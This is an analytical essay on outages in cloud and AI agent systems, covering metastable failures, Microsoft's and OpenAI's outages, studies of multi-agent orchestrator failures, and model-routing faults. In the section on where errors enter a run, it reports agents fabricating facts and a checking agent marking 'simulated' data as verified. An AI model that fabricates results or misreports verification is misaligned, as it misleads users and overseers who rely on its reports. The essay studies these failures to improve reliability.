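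Agent stacks contain a lot of data that changes how code behaves, such as prompts, tool descriptions and routing rules. The first outages of this kind have already affected the models that agents use. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud (2026), customers using Gemini through Google's cloud got errors for almost two hours, whichever model they had chosen. Google has not published how quickly the change spread, but several of its own products that rely on Gemini, including a support agent, also failed.

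## Overload that continues after its trigger is gone

Google and Cloudflare recovered within hours of replacing the bad data. In other outages, removing the original cause does not restore the service. A brief event overloads the service, the overload creates extra work, and the extra work keeps it overloaded after the event ends. This happened at AWS in October 2025, when the program that renews leases on EC2's servers stayed overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered.

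In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named this kind of overload a metastable failure, using examples from Facebook. They argued that it can happen without broken hardware, a configuration error or a software bug, and that its root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

The framework has three states. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough disturbance (the trigger) can push it into metastable failure. In the metastable failure state, the system is overloaded and does almost no useful work, and a feedback loop (the sustaining effect) keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Operators run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because spare machines are expensive.

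Brooker (2021) thought the paper important but said it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew this kind of problem well.

### A ten-second dip

Suppose a group of servers can answer 1,000 requests a second, receives 800, and answers them in order of arrival. Each client waits two seconds for an answer before retrying, at most twice. The servers cannot detect that a client has stopped waiting, so they still process the abandoned request. Then a network fault halves the servers' capacity for ten seconds.

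| Seconds since the dip began | Capacity per second | Requests arriving per second | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5.3 | 500 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5.3 to 7.3 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,800 |
| 7.3 to 10 | 500 | 2,400 | About 8,900 |
| After 10 | 1,000 | 2,400 | Grows by 1,400 a second |

Requests that arrive more than 3.3 seconds into the dip wait longer than two seconds, so their clients start retrying at 5.3 seconds and again at 7.3. When the dip ends, the servers are healthy again, but the queue is almost nine seconds long, so every answer arrives after its client has timed out. The clients keep retrying, so 2,400 requests a second keep arriving, and the service stays down even though all its machines are working at full speed.

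Without retries, the queue would have held 3,000 requests at the end of the dip and cleared in 15 seconds. The length of the dip also matters. A five-second dip would have done no harm, because no request would have waited as long as two seconds.

Retries are still useful in normal operation. If one request in 100 fails at random, two retries cut the failure rate to one in a million. This assumes that attempts fail independently, which is false in an overload, just as it is for redundant copies that share a fault.

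Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system is safe:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \, w_C}.$$

Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, $w_L$ is the most that the feedback loop can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the most that it can divide the capacity. With two retries, $w_L$ is 3. The example has no loss of capacity after the dip, so $w_C$ is 1 and the threshold is 333 requests a second, well below the load of 800. To recover, the operators would have to turn away nearly 60% of new requests until the queue cleared, or add enough machines to handle more than 2,400 requests a second. If clients retried without limit, no load would be safe.

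Restarting the servers to empty the queue would not work either. Clients that were still waiting would retry, so 2,400 requests a second would keep arriving for another two seconds. That is enough to build a new queue 2.8 seconds long, and the loop would start again.

When several layers retry, their attempts multiply. If an agent's orchestrator, its harness and the library that calls the model each make up to three attempts, one task that keeps failing at the model could produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, and the safe load would drop to a 27th of capacity.

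Capacity can also fall and stay down. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second behind a cache that answers 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives up to ten times the requests it can handle. Its responses time out, so the cache stays empty. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day lengthened a core service's queues. The program then spent more time clearing unused memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queues further. The service recovered only after engineers had cut the load several times and restarted it.

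### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The Twitter case brings the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures, and operators reduced the load directly in more than 55% of them. About 45% were triggered by problems such as a faulty configuration, a bad release or an old bug, and about 35% by a load spike. In 45% of the failures, there was more than one trigger.

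Only 21 of the hundreds of reports describe metastable failures, but these failures tend to be long. The 18 with a published duration had a median of about 5.6 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In the product $f \cdot d \cdot b$, metastable failures seem to have a low $f$ and a high $d$. The high $d$ is partly a selection effect, since companies mostly publish reports on serious outages. Huang and colleagues also had to use judgement where a report was vague, and they marked some cases as only plausible.

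"Metastable Failures in the Wild" attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages in about a decade to metastable failures. The October 2025 outage would add a fifth, since the failure of EC2's lease manager fits the definition. The four had different triggers. A network configuration change triggered the April 2011 outage, which lasted almost 67 hours. A power loss triggered the June 2014 outage, and a short time limit for servers to exchange status messages helped keep it going for more than four hours. Classifying outages by first cause would put that one under power, although the software that coordinated the servers was probably responsible for much of its length.

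Control planes are prone to such loops because every machine in a fleet may contact them at the same moment after an interruption. But the definition does not require a control plane. The servers in the worked example are data-plane servers, and their own clients keep them down.

Operators rarely know how close their systems are to overload that sustains itself. One database cluster in the study ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself from a very large overload when the trigger ended, but few companies can afford that much idle hardware. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for predicting whether a system has metastable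 states. Such models can only include feedback loops that someone has thought of, and Microsoft's outage in November 2026 depended on a bug that nobody knew about.

### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on 12 November, most users began to lose access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The outage hit 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives its official length as 23 hours and 50 minutes, though email began arriving in Redmond's own organisation after about 18 hours. An outage of the official length would use up 27 years of permitted downtime for a service that promises 99.99% availability.

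Microsoft published a preliminary report on 15 November and replaced it with a final one on 20 November. Both trace the outage to the network gateway, a large group of servers that receives users' connections and passes them to services such as Exchange Online. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), a Windows fix made specially for these servers contained a latent defect. Under certain loads, threads in a Windows process competed for the same lock, and the server ran out of processor time and memory.

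Microsoft began deploying the fix in July, in stages over several weeks. It saw no problems for more than three months, so the staged rollout was too short to catch the defect. Load tests had missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines, and the contention is worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

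Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different designs so that many services can switch from one to the other. About fifteen hours earlier, at 01:07 UTC, an automated failover had moved Teams traffic onto the one that Exchange Online uses. Load rose gradually through the day, and automation handled isolated server failures in some regions. Nearly 14% of that gateway's servers were out of service, so each of the others was carrying about 16% more than its usual share even before the Teams traffic.

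The explanation for that missing capacity has changed. The preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a public statement made during the recovery, in which the company blamed a fault in an earlier "network capacity upgrade" that surfaced after a recent network change, and ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as causes.

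When servers stopped responding, the traffic management system sent their users to servers that still worked. This is the right response when a few machines break, but here the extra load made the surviving servers more likely to hit the same defect. If $k$ of $N$ equal servers have failed, each survivor carries $N/(N-k)$ times its usual load. If a server locks up at 1.5 times its usual load, losing a third of the servers is enough to bring down the rest. The defect spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Redirecting all users to the remaining servers would have given each one more than five times its usual load.

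Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units, grouped into regions, which should have confined the damage. A separate fault let the failure cross these partitions.

Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint switched away from the faulty gateway, so Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online was too large to move, and waiting traffic overwhelmed each of its servers as it restarted, as in the worked example. The automated recovery tools were not designed for a failure this wide, and engineers could not quickly roll back a change made months earlier. Instead, they wrote an update that restored the old Windows code. They then took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of a region, and restarted them with the update before letting traffic back in. Large groups presumably helped because a few servers returning alone would have received all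 the waiting traffic.

The final report also describes damage that the downtime figure leaves out. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) summarises it:

- Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced.
- Microsoft's tool for removing malicious emails after delivery worked more slowly, because it lacked current threat information.
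- When the service that checks links was failing, some users could skip the check, depending on their organisation's settings.

Customers got their first notice about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began.

The outage was probably a metastable failure that the bug made much easier to enter, though it is uncertain whether it was metastable in the strict sense. The overload sustained itself, since servers failed again on restarting, and it lasted through the North American night, after the traffic peak that helped start it had passed. Lock contention is also among the sustaining effects that Huang and colleagues found. But the bug remained until engineers removed it, and they limited the returning traffic at the same time, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether limiting the traffic alone would have ended the overload.

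### Which plane failed at Microsoft

The gateway carries users' traffic, so by the usual definition it belongs to the data plane. The defect was in the operating system on the gateway's servers, and Govindan and colleagues' study of Google's network failures also puts operating-system limits in the data plane. On this reading, the largest outage of the year was a data-plane outage.

Control software did contribute, however. An automated failover added the Teams traffic, maintenance removed capacity, and the traffic management system passed the load from failed servers to healthy ones. Govindan and colleagues classified failures during planned operations as management-plane failures, which might include this outage, since the final report names maintenance as one of the conditions. But when a link broke during maintenance that should have been safe, they classified it as a data-plane failure.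 Microsoft says the maintenance in this outage should have been harmless, which suggests the data plane here too.

Perfect gateway software would have prevented all of the downtime. Perfect partitions would have kept it inside one region or a smaller unit. A perfect traffic manager would have sent the surviving part of the fleet no more traffic than it could handle, which would have turned some users away but probably kept most of the fleet running. A traffic manager that limited traffic too strictly would also turn users away on days when the surviving part could have coped, which is presumably why Microsoft's kept redirecting traffic.

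The incident is best described as a failure of a shared data-plane layer that automation made global. It supports the arguments that redundancy concentrates downtime in whatever the copies share and that coordination can make failures larger. It counts slightly against the claim that control planes fail more often than data planes.

It also fits Hochstein's conjecture about reliable systems, since the new code was a fix and the extra load came from a failover. Using two gateways of different designs is a good defence against common-cause failures, because a Windows defect in one should not affect the other. Moving Teams onto the Exchange Online gateway temporarily removed that separation, though the ability to switch gateways later let Teams move off it.

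### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

In OpenAI's outage, the overloaded part was clearly a control plane. A new monitoring service overwhelmed the Kubernetes API servers, and services then lost the DNS answers they needed to find each other. OpenAI was installing the monitoring service to improve reliability by collecting detailed measurements of the control plane. The disruption lasted from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024).

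Every machine ran operations whose load grew in proportion to the size of the cluster, so $N$ machines produced a total load proportional to $N \times N$. A cluster of 5,000 machines would put 2,500 times as much load on its API servers as a test cluster of 100. Larger clusters have stronger API servers, but not 2,500 times stronger. According to the passages quoted in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024), OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters, and the control plane went down in most of the large ones.

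Stored DNS answers kept services running while the rollout continued, which hid the damage and delayed the warning. The rollout had started 25 minutes before the disruption began, so there was more time to react than PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* suggests when it reports that the outage began four minutes after the deployment. In the formula $b = \min(1, D/S)$, the delayed warning means a larger $D$ and so a wider reach.

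Engineers knew they had to delete the monitoring service, but they were locked out because deleting it required the Kubernetes API, which the service was overwhelming. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative API to keep new expensive requests from arriving, and gave the API servers more resources. The first two steps reduce load and the third raises capacity, which are the two ways out of a metastable failure that Huang and colleagues describe. Once engineers could get in and delete the service, the clusters recovered.

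The OpenAI outage probably was not a metastable failure, though it looked like one. In a metastable failure, the overload continues after the trigger is gone. At OpenAI the trigger kept running for most of the outage because the overload prevented anyone from switching it off. Empty DNS caches may have added some load, as in the database example, but the recovery after the deletion suggests that the monitoring service caused most of the overload. To recover from a metastable failure, operators have to cut the load well below normal, while OpenAI mainly needed access to the cluster that still worked when the API servers were saturated.

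Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, argues that a couple of lines of Kubernetes configuration could have made the incident much less severe by removing DNS's hidden dependency on the control plane. Mauskop works at Render, a hosting company that had run into the same problem, and the argument assumes that OpenAI's clusters resembled Render's. If the argument is right, the monitoring service would still have taken down the control plane, but running services would have kept finding each other, and users might have noticed little.

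OpenAI had another control-plane outage on 26 November 2025. Two outages in a year are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially without knowing how often the machines that run the models failed over the same period.

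## How orchestrators fail and how often

OpenAI's control-plane outages were visible because services stopped working. An orchestrator can also stop, but it can fail while still running, by sending out a bad plan and combining the results into an answer that looks fine. Most of the evidence comes from logs of failed runs, which are useful for learning how orchestrators fail but not how often.

### One task from plan to answer

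Suppose a user asks an agent system how ten countries treat tenants' deposits when a landlord goes bankrupt. An orchestrator plans the research and assigns each country to a worker agent.

The orchestrator starts by making a single plan, and every later step depends on it. If the orchestrator misreads the question as one about bankrupt tenants, ten workers may carefully research the wrong subject. The error ruins the whole run without causing a crash that would reveal it.

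Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each worker. A mistake in the brief for Japan affects only Japan, but a mistake in wording shared by all the briefs affects every country. Ordinary code then delivers the briefs, and its failures are easier to notice. In one bug report from *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent sent structured data to a delegation tool that accepted only plain text.

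The workers may save their findings in a shared store, and there is usually only one. If it loses the entry for Japan, the orchestrator may leave Japan out or guess. In another of the bug reports, a framework failed to merge updates from parallel agents, so the final record lacked some agents' contributions. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a similar problem, when two programs updated the same DNS record and the older update overwrote the newer one.

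Then the orchestrator reads the ten reports and combines them. Losing a report here does little harm, because the orchestrator can request it from the worker again. The larger danger is that the orchestrator drops a correct finding or blends two conflicting ones into a sentence that neither supports.

A checker, which may be a separate agent or the orchestrator itself, decides whether the answer is good enough. Rejecting a good answer wastes some work, but accepting a bad one sends it to the user, because no later step looks for errors.

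Finally, something has to end the run, usually the harness. Stopping too early loses the unfinished countries, and a run that never stops costs money and returns nothing. One user reported that a chain of agents stopped after the first agent. Another reported that tasks repeated in a loop and the agent that should have combined the results never ran.

There is only one copy of the plan, the store, the combined answer, the checker and the stopping rule. The ten workers are not redundant either, because each covers a different country and the answer needs all ten.

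### Counts of symptoms and bugs

The best-known count of such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025). The paper presents MAST, a taxonomy built from the logs of 1,642 runs across seven frameworks. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. A language model labelled the failures using 14 categories that human annotators had applied consistently.

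| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

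*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites these results as evidence that multi-agent systems fail "in production" 41% to 87% of the time, mostly because of coordination defects rather than weak models. The results don't support either claim. The tasks were benchmark problems in coding, mathematics and general assistance, run on models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The failure groups also describe symptoms rather than causes. An agent may repeat a finished step because its memory is badly designed or because its model is weak.

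Two redesigns raised success by 9.4% and 15.6% with the same model, which is better evidence that design matters. But most of the failures remained, so these gains don't show that design was the main cause.

The mix of symptoms also depends on how a system is built. In each system Cemri and Pan studied, the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context, and finds no equivalent of repeated steps, lost conversation history or conversation resets, three categories that make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. Agents with separate contexts have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

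Newer models are still weak at checking work. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other category of error. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because some agent has usually accepted the wrong answer when a run ends with one.

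Rehman and colleagues looked for failures in project issues instead of run logs. They collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports, questions and requests) from 21 open-source projects, then used a language model and manual review to pick out the 944 about multi-agent behaviour. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0%, ahead of memory and shared state at 14.7%. Problems with the model itself made up only 1.6%. The most common orchestration problems were failed handoffs between agents (62 issues) and steps running in the wrong order (40).

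Of the issues, 57.2% had an identified cause. Workflow problems, such as missing stopping conditions or data lost in a handoff, made up 29.4% of those causes. Most of these faults are in ordinary code.

Both findings partly follow from how Rehman and colleagues chose the issues. They discarded problems that involved only one agent, so coordination was bound to rank high. Users also tend to report problems that a project's developers can fix. Someone whose orchestrator writes a poor plan is more likely to change the prompt or the model than to open an issue, so 1.6% probably understates how often the model is at fault. The selection may also have missed many relevant issues. Two researchers judged 20% of a random trial sample of 500 relevant, but the final set is 4% of all the issues.

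### Where errors enter a run

A symptom or a bug report doesn't show when a run first went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from the first mistake to the final failure. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Its runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal, and from CaptainAgent, in which a manager automatically assembles a team of experts.

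Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and filled in a record of 38 fields. No human repeated the work, so the finer distinctions are uncertain. Claude's locations for the mistakes are more reliable. In the Who&When runs, where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the first mistake within one step of it in 59% of cases and later than it in only 11 of 88.

The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure showed. In 42% of runs, that mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information to decide correctly. In 26%, an agent made up a fact or a result, and in 11% it misread or ignored something it had observed. Thirteen runs went wrong before any work had started. In ten of those, the CaptainAgent manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never saw the user's question.

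In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger that detects loops, but its new plans usually still contained the false belief that had caused the loop.

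These figures come from a sample of failures, so they don't show that agents ignore contrary evidence 88% of the time. A run in which an agent noticed its mistake and corrected it probably succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. The same bias affects the finding that no response worked.

Claude also judged which controls could have detected and reached each fault:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
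|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker did not use | 74% |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls, so the percentages are upper bounds on what each could have prevented. The judge's 74% is probably the biggest overestimate, because a judge that reads all the evidence still has to recognise which part matters, and the agents in these runs often had the evidence too.

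Rolling back is the standard remedy for a bad configuration, but restoring an agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the mistake after a rollback. Azure Front Door had a similar problem in October 2025, when bad settings overwrote the copy that its automatic rollback relied on.

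### An answer that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues noticed that in many Magentic-One logs, the orchestrator crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected its request for the model to update the progress ledger. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 runs in Who&When found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the other 126. The search did not depend on Claude's judgement. The script supplied an answer in 25 of the 26 runs. Who&When's human annotators attributed four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to other agents, mostly the web surfer.

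Each run had only one copy of the orchestrator, so losing it ended the run, much as losing a control plane can. A crash is a fail-stop failure and should have been visible, but the harness made it silent by printing an answer, and even people studying the logs for failures blamed the wrong part. Some of these runs may already have been failing when the filter was triggered, so the filter did not necessarily cause all 26 failures.

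The fix is a few lines of ordinary code that report an error instead of an answer. A better model would help only if it wrote requests that passed the filter.

### Whether a central orchestrator contains errors

An orchestrator that reads every worker's output can catch mistakes but can also add its own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for each design.

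| Design | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the logs | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | None |
| Independent workers, outputs simply joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Workers that debate each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Workers under a central orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Orchestrator plus direct messages between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

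Kim and colleagues' error amplification figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produce. People often misread them as showing that independent workers made 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The measure is hard to interpret because independent workers have the highest figure even though they don't coordinate. They failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, while a central orchestrator failed about as many as a single agent. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for the other measures of coordination.

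An orchestrator limited errors compared with leaving the workers unchecked. For example, it cut the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information from 24.1% to 8.3%. Debate between workers did nearly as well without a central orchestrator, and neither design clearly beat a single agent on average.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents can research regulations, company filings and operations separately, the central design solved 80.8% more tasks than a single agent. On planning in the video game Minecraft, it solved 50.3% fewer. In one example, a single agent crafted an item in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. It also used much of the budget on messages.

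The fixed budget partly explains the weak results for multi-agent designs. Operators usually give these designs more computing power, which is much of their appeal. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, drawing on an argument by Ao and colleagues, point out the opposite bias in most other comparisons. If a team of agents has more tools or reads more text than the single agent it is compared with, a better result may come from the extra information rather than from coordination.

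One experiment compared coordination designs while holding information constant. It treated coordination as a separate layer that specifies which agents exist, who can message whom, who decides, how the system combines outputs and when it stops. The researchers ran five versions of this layer on 100 prediction markets, all with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template. Before the test, they predicted how each version would affect how well the stated probabilities matched how often events happened, and how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not. Three of the five predictions held, but no pair of versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so 100 markets were too few to show that coordination design matters much when information is equal.

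*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model of containment in which a worker's error reaches the final answer only if the hub misses it. If the hub catches a fraction $d$ of errors, each subtask's chance of spoiling the answer falls from $p$ to $p(1-d)$. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 don't count errors, but if they did, the drop would correspond to a hub that catches about 74% of them.

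The model assumes that workers fail independently and that the hub catches every kind of error at the same rate. An orchestrator that runs on the same AI model as its workers may share their misconceptions and therefore miss the resulting errors. The beta-factor model describes this kind of common-cause failure in redundant machines.

### Ten subtasks and one orchestrator

Redundancy makes a cloud coordinator the main source of downtime because any surviving copy can serve the users. Workers on a task are different, since the run needs all of them. If the orchestrator fails with probability $o$ and each of $n$ workers with probability $f$, independently, the run fails with probability

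$$1 - (1 - o)(1 - f)^n.$$

Adding copies lowered the corresponding figure for servers, but adding subtasks raises this one. Consider the ten countries, with illustrative numbers:

| Worker success per subtask | Orchestrator failure | Runs that fail | Failed runs in which the orchestrator failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 43% | 12% |
| 95%, with checks and one rerun | 5% | 18% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 5.9% | 84% |
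| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 2.0% (20 decisions at 0.1% each) | 3.0% | 67% |

When workers succeed 95% of the time, their errors cause most failures, and the orchestrator causes only a small share. In the second row, the orchestrator catches three quarters of the workers' errors and has the worker retry once. Fewer runs fail, but the orchestrator's share of the failures more than doubles, even though the orchestrator is no worse than before. Redundancy has the same effect in a cloud.

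In the third row, the workers have become very reliable and the orchestrator has not, so the orchestrator failed in 84% of failed runs. This case most resembles a control plane. But a cloud's control plane and machines run different software, so one can improve while the other stays the same, whereas an orchestrator and its workers often run on the same model. If the orchestrator improves as much as the workers do, it fails in 9% of failed runs, a smaller share than at the start.

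That 9% assumes that the orchestrator's whole job is no harder than one subtask, but in practice it makes many decisions. If it makes two for every subtask, one to write the brief and one to accept the result, and each is as reliable as a worker, it fails in two thirds of failed runs. So an orchestrator can be the main source of failure without being worse than its workers at any single step. Whether coordinators fail more often depends on whether one counts failures per run or per decision, just as Facebook's network figures depended on counting incidents per device.

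The evidence on real systems is mixed. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributed 32.4% of failures in four systems to workers and most to the orchestrator. With ten subtasks per run, and ignoring runs in which both failed, the orchestrator would be about 20 times as likely to fail in a run as a worker is on one subtask. That ratio is plausible if the orchestrator makes a long series of decisions in each run, but not if it makes only one.

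Assigning blame takes judgement, so experiments that change only one component are more informative. Zhu and colleagues kept seven workers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and changed only the orchestrator's model, testing each on 679 tasks built by working backwards from known answers. Success rates ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the orchestrator clearly mattered. But when they replaced the workers' outputs with correct evidence, the early swings in the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call next shrank from 3.16 to 0.49 on their measure. So some failures that look like the orchestrator's probably begin with confusing reports from the workers.

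Kim and colleagues varied the strength of both the orchestrator and the workers on a web-research benchmark and got a different result from Zhu and colleagues. For all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers solved 42% of tasks, compared with 32% for a team made up entirely of strong models. The benchmark favours strong workers because finding obscure facts on the web is mostly their job, whereas Zhu and colleagues' tasks mainly required calling the right worker in the right order. Whether the orchestrator or the workers are the weak point seems to depend on which part of the task is difficult. Benchmarks such as *OrchestraBench* (2026), which tests orchestration failures and recovery, may help to separate the effects of the orchestrator and the workers.

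### Which faults better models would remove

In Wang and colleagues' sample, 79% of the first mistakes were wrong decisions, fabrications or misreadings, which better models should make less often. The others were faulty briefs, bad handoffs and problems with tools or the environment. A better manager model would also write fewer faulty briefs, so the share of mistakes that better models could prevent may be higher than 79%. Rehman and colleagues' bug reports suggest almost the reverse, since most of the causes were in ordinary code. The two findings can both be true, because logs from a working framework mostly contain the model's mistakes, while a bug tracker mostly contains the framework's.

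More reasoning does not always help an orchestrator. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator, Zhu and colleagues found that switching from high to low reasoning effort cut token use by about 69% and raised the share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%, which is still low. They think the model's long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so this may not hold for current models.

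Bugs in the harness limit what better models can achieve. Suppose the orchestrator's 5% failure rate consists of 4% from the model and 1% from bugs. If the model becomes fifty times as reliable, each worker fails on 0.1% of subtasks and the orchestrator's model fails in 0.08% of runs. The whole run then fails 2.1% of the time, and 48% of those failures involve a harness bug, up from about 2%. Better models might find and fix these bugs, but someone has to assign them that work, whereas a model upgrade improves every plan automatically.

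Harness bugs also reach more users than bad plans do. A bad plan spoils one task, so it adds to $f$ in the product $f \cdot d \cdot b$ but has a tiny $b$. A bug in a framework release affects everyone who installs the release and uses the broken feature. One user of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, reported that a group chat between agents worked in version 0.2.10 and broke in 0.2.13. Users who had not upgraded kept a working version, which slowed the spread much as a staged rollout would. The operator of a hosted agent service can change the harness for all its customers at once, so a similar bug there could spread as fast as a bad configuration file in a cloud.

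## Model routers and shared model providers

Besides the harness, all users of a hosted agent service share a model router and a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers run the model. One agent task can involve a hundred requests to a model, so even a rare fault in either can affect a large share of tasks.

### Choosing a model, then a server

Engineers use "routing" for two decisions. The first is which model should handle a request, based on things like the text of the message and the tools the request needs. The second is which machine or company should run that model, based on the length of the prompt, how busy and healthy each group of servers is, and sometimes which server handled the previous message. A provider makes the second decision among its own servers, and a customer that buys from several providers makes a similar one among them.

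Each routing decision needs a fallback, such as a default model or a spare server. The fallback keeps answers coming during a failure, but it can hide the fault. A misrouted network packet often never arrives, whereas almost any model will answer almost any prompt. If a router stops and every request goes to a small default model, users still get fluent replies. Ordinary monitoring counts errors and delays, and a misrouted request may cause neither.

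Something like this happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The product relied on a router, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes as assigning each prompt to one of four variants of the model, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). His description is too vague to calculate the fault's impact. Presumably prompts that needed the reasoning mode got the fast model instead, and ChatGPT stayed up.

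In his longer post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to show users more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. These changes would help users notice a routing fault or work around it. OpenAI also planned to adjust the router's "decision boundary". That addresses a separate problem, since a router that is running normally can still choose an unsuitable model.

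### Anthropic's misrouted requests

The best-documented case of misrouting is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some short requests to servers it was preparing for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why.

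The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks, until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and finished rolling it out on its own platforms by 16 September.

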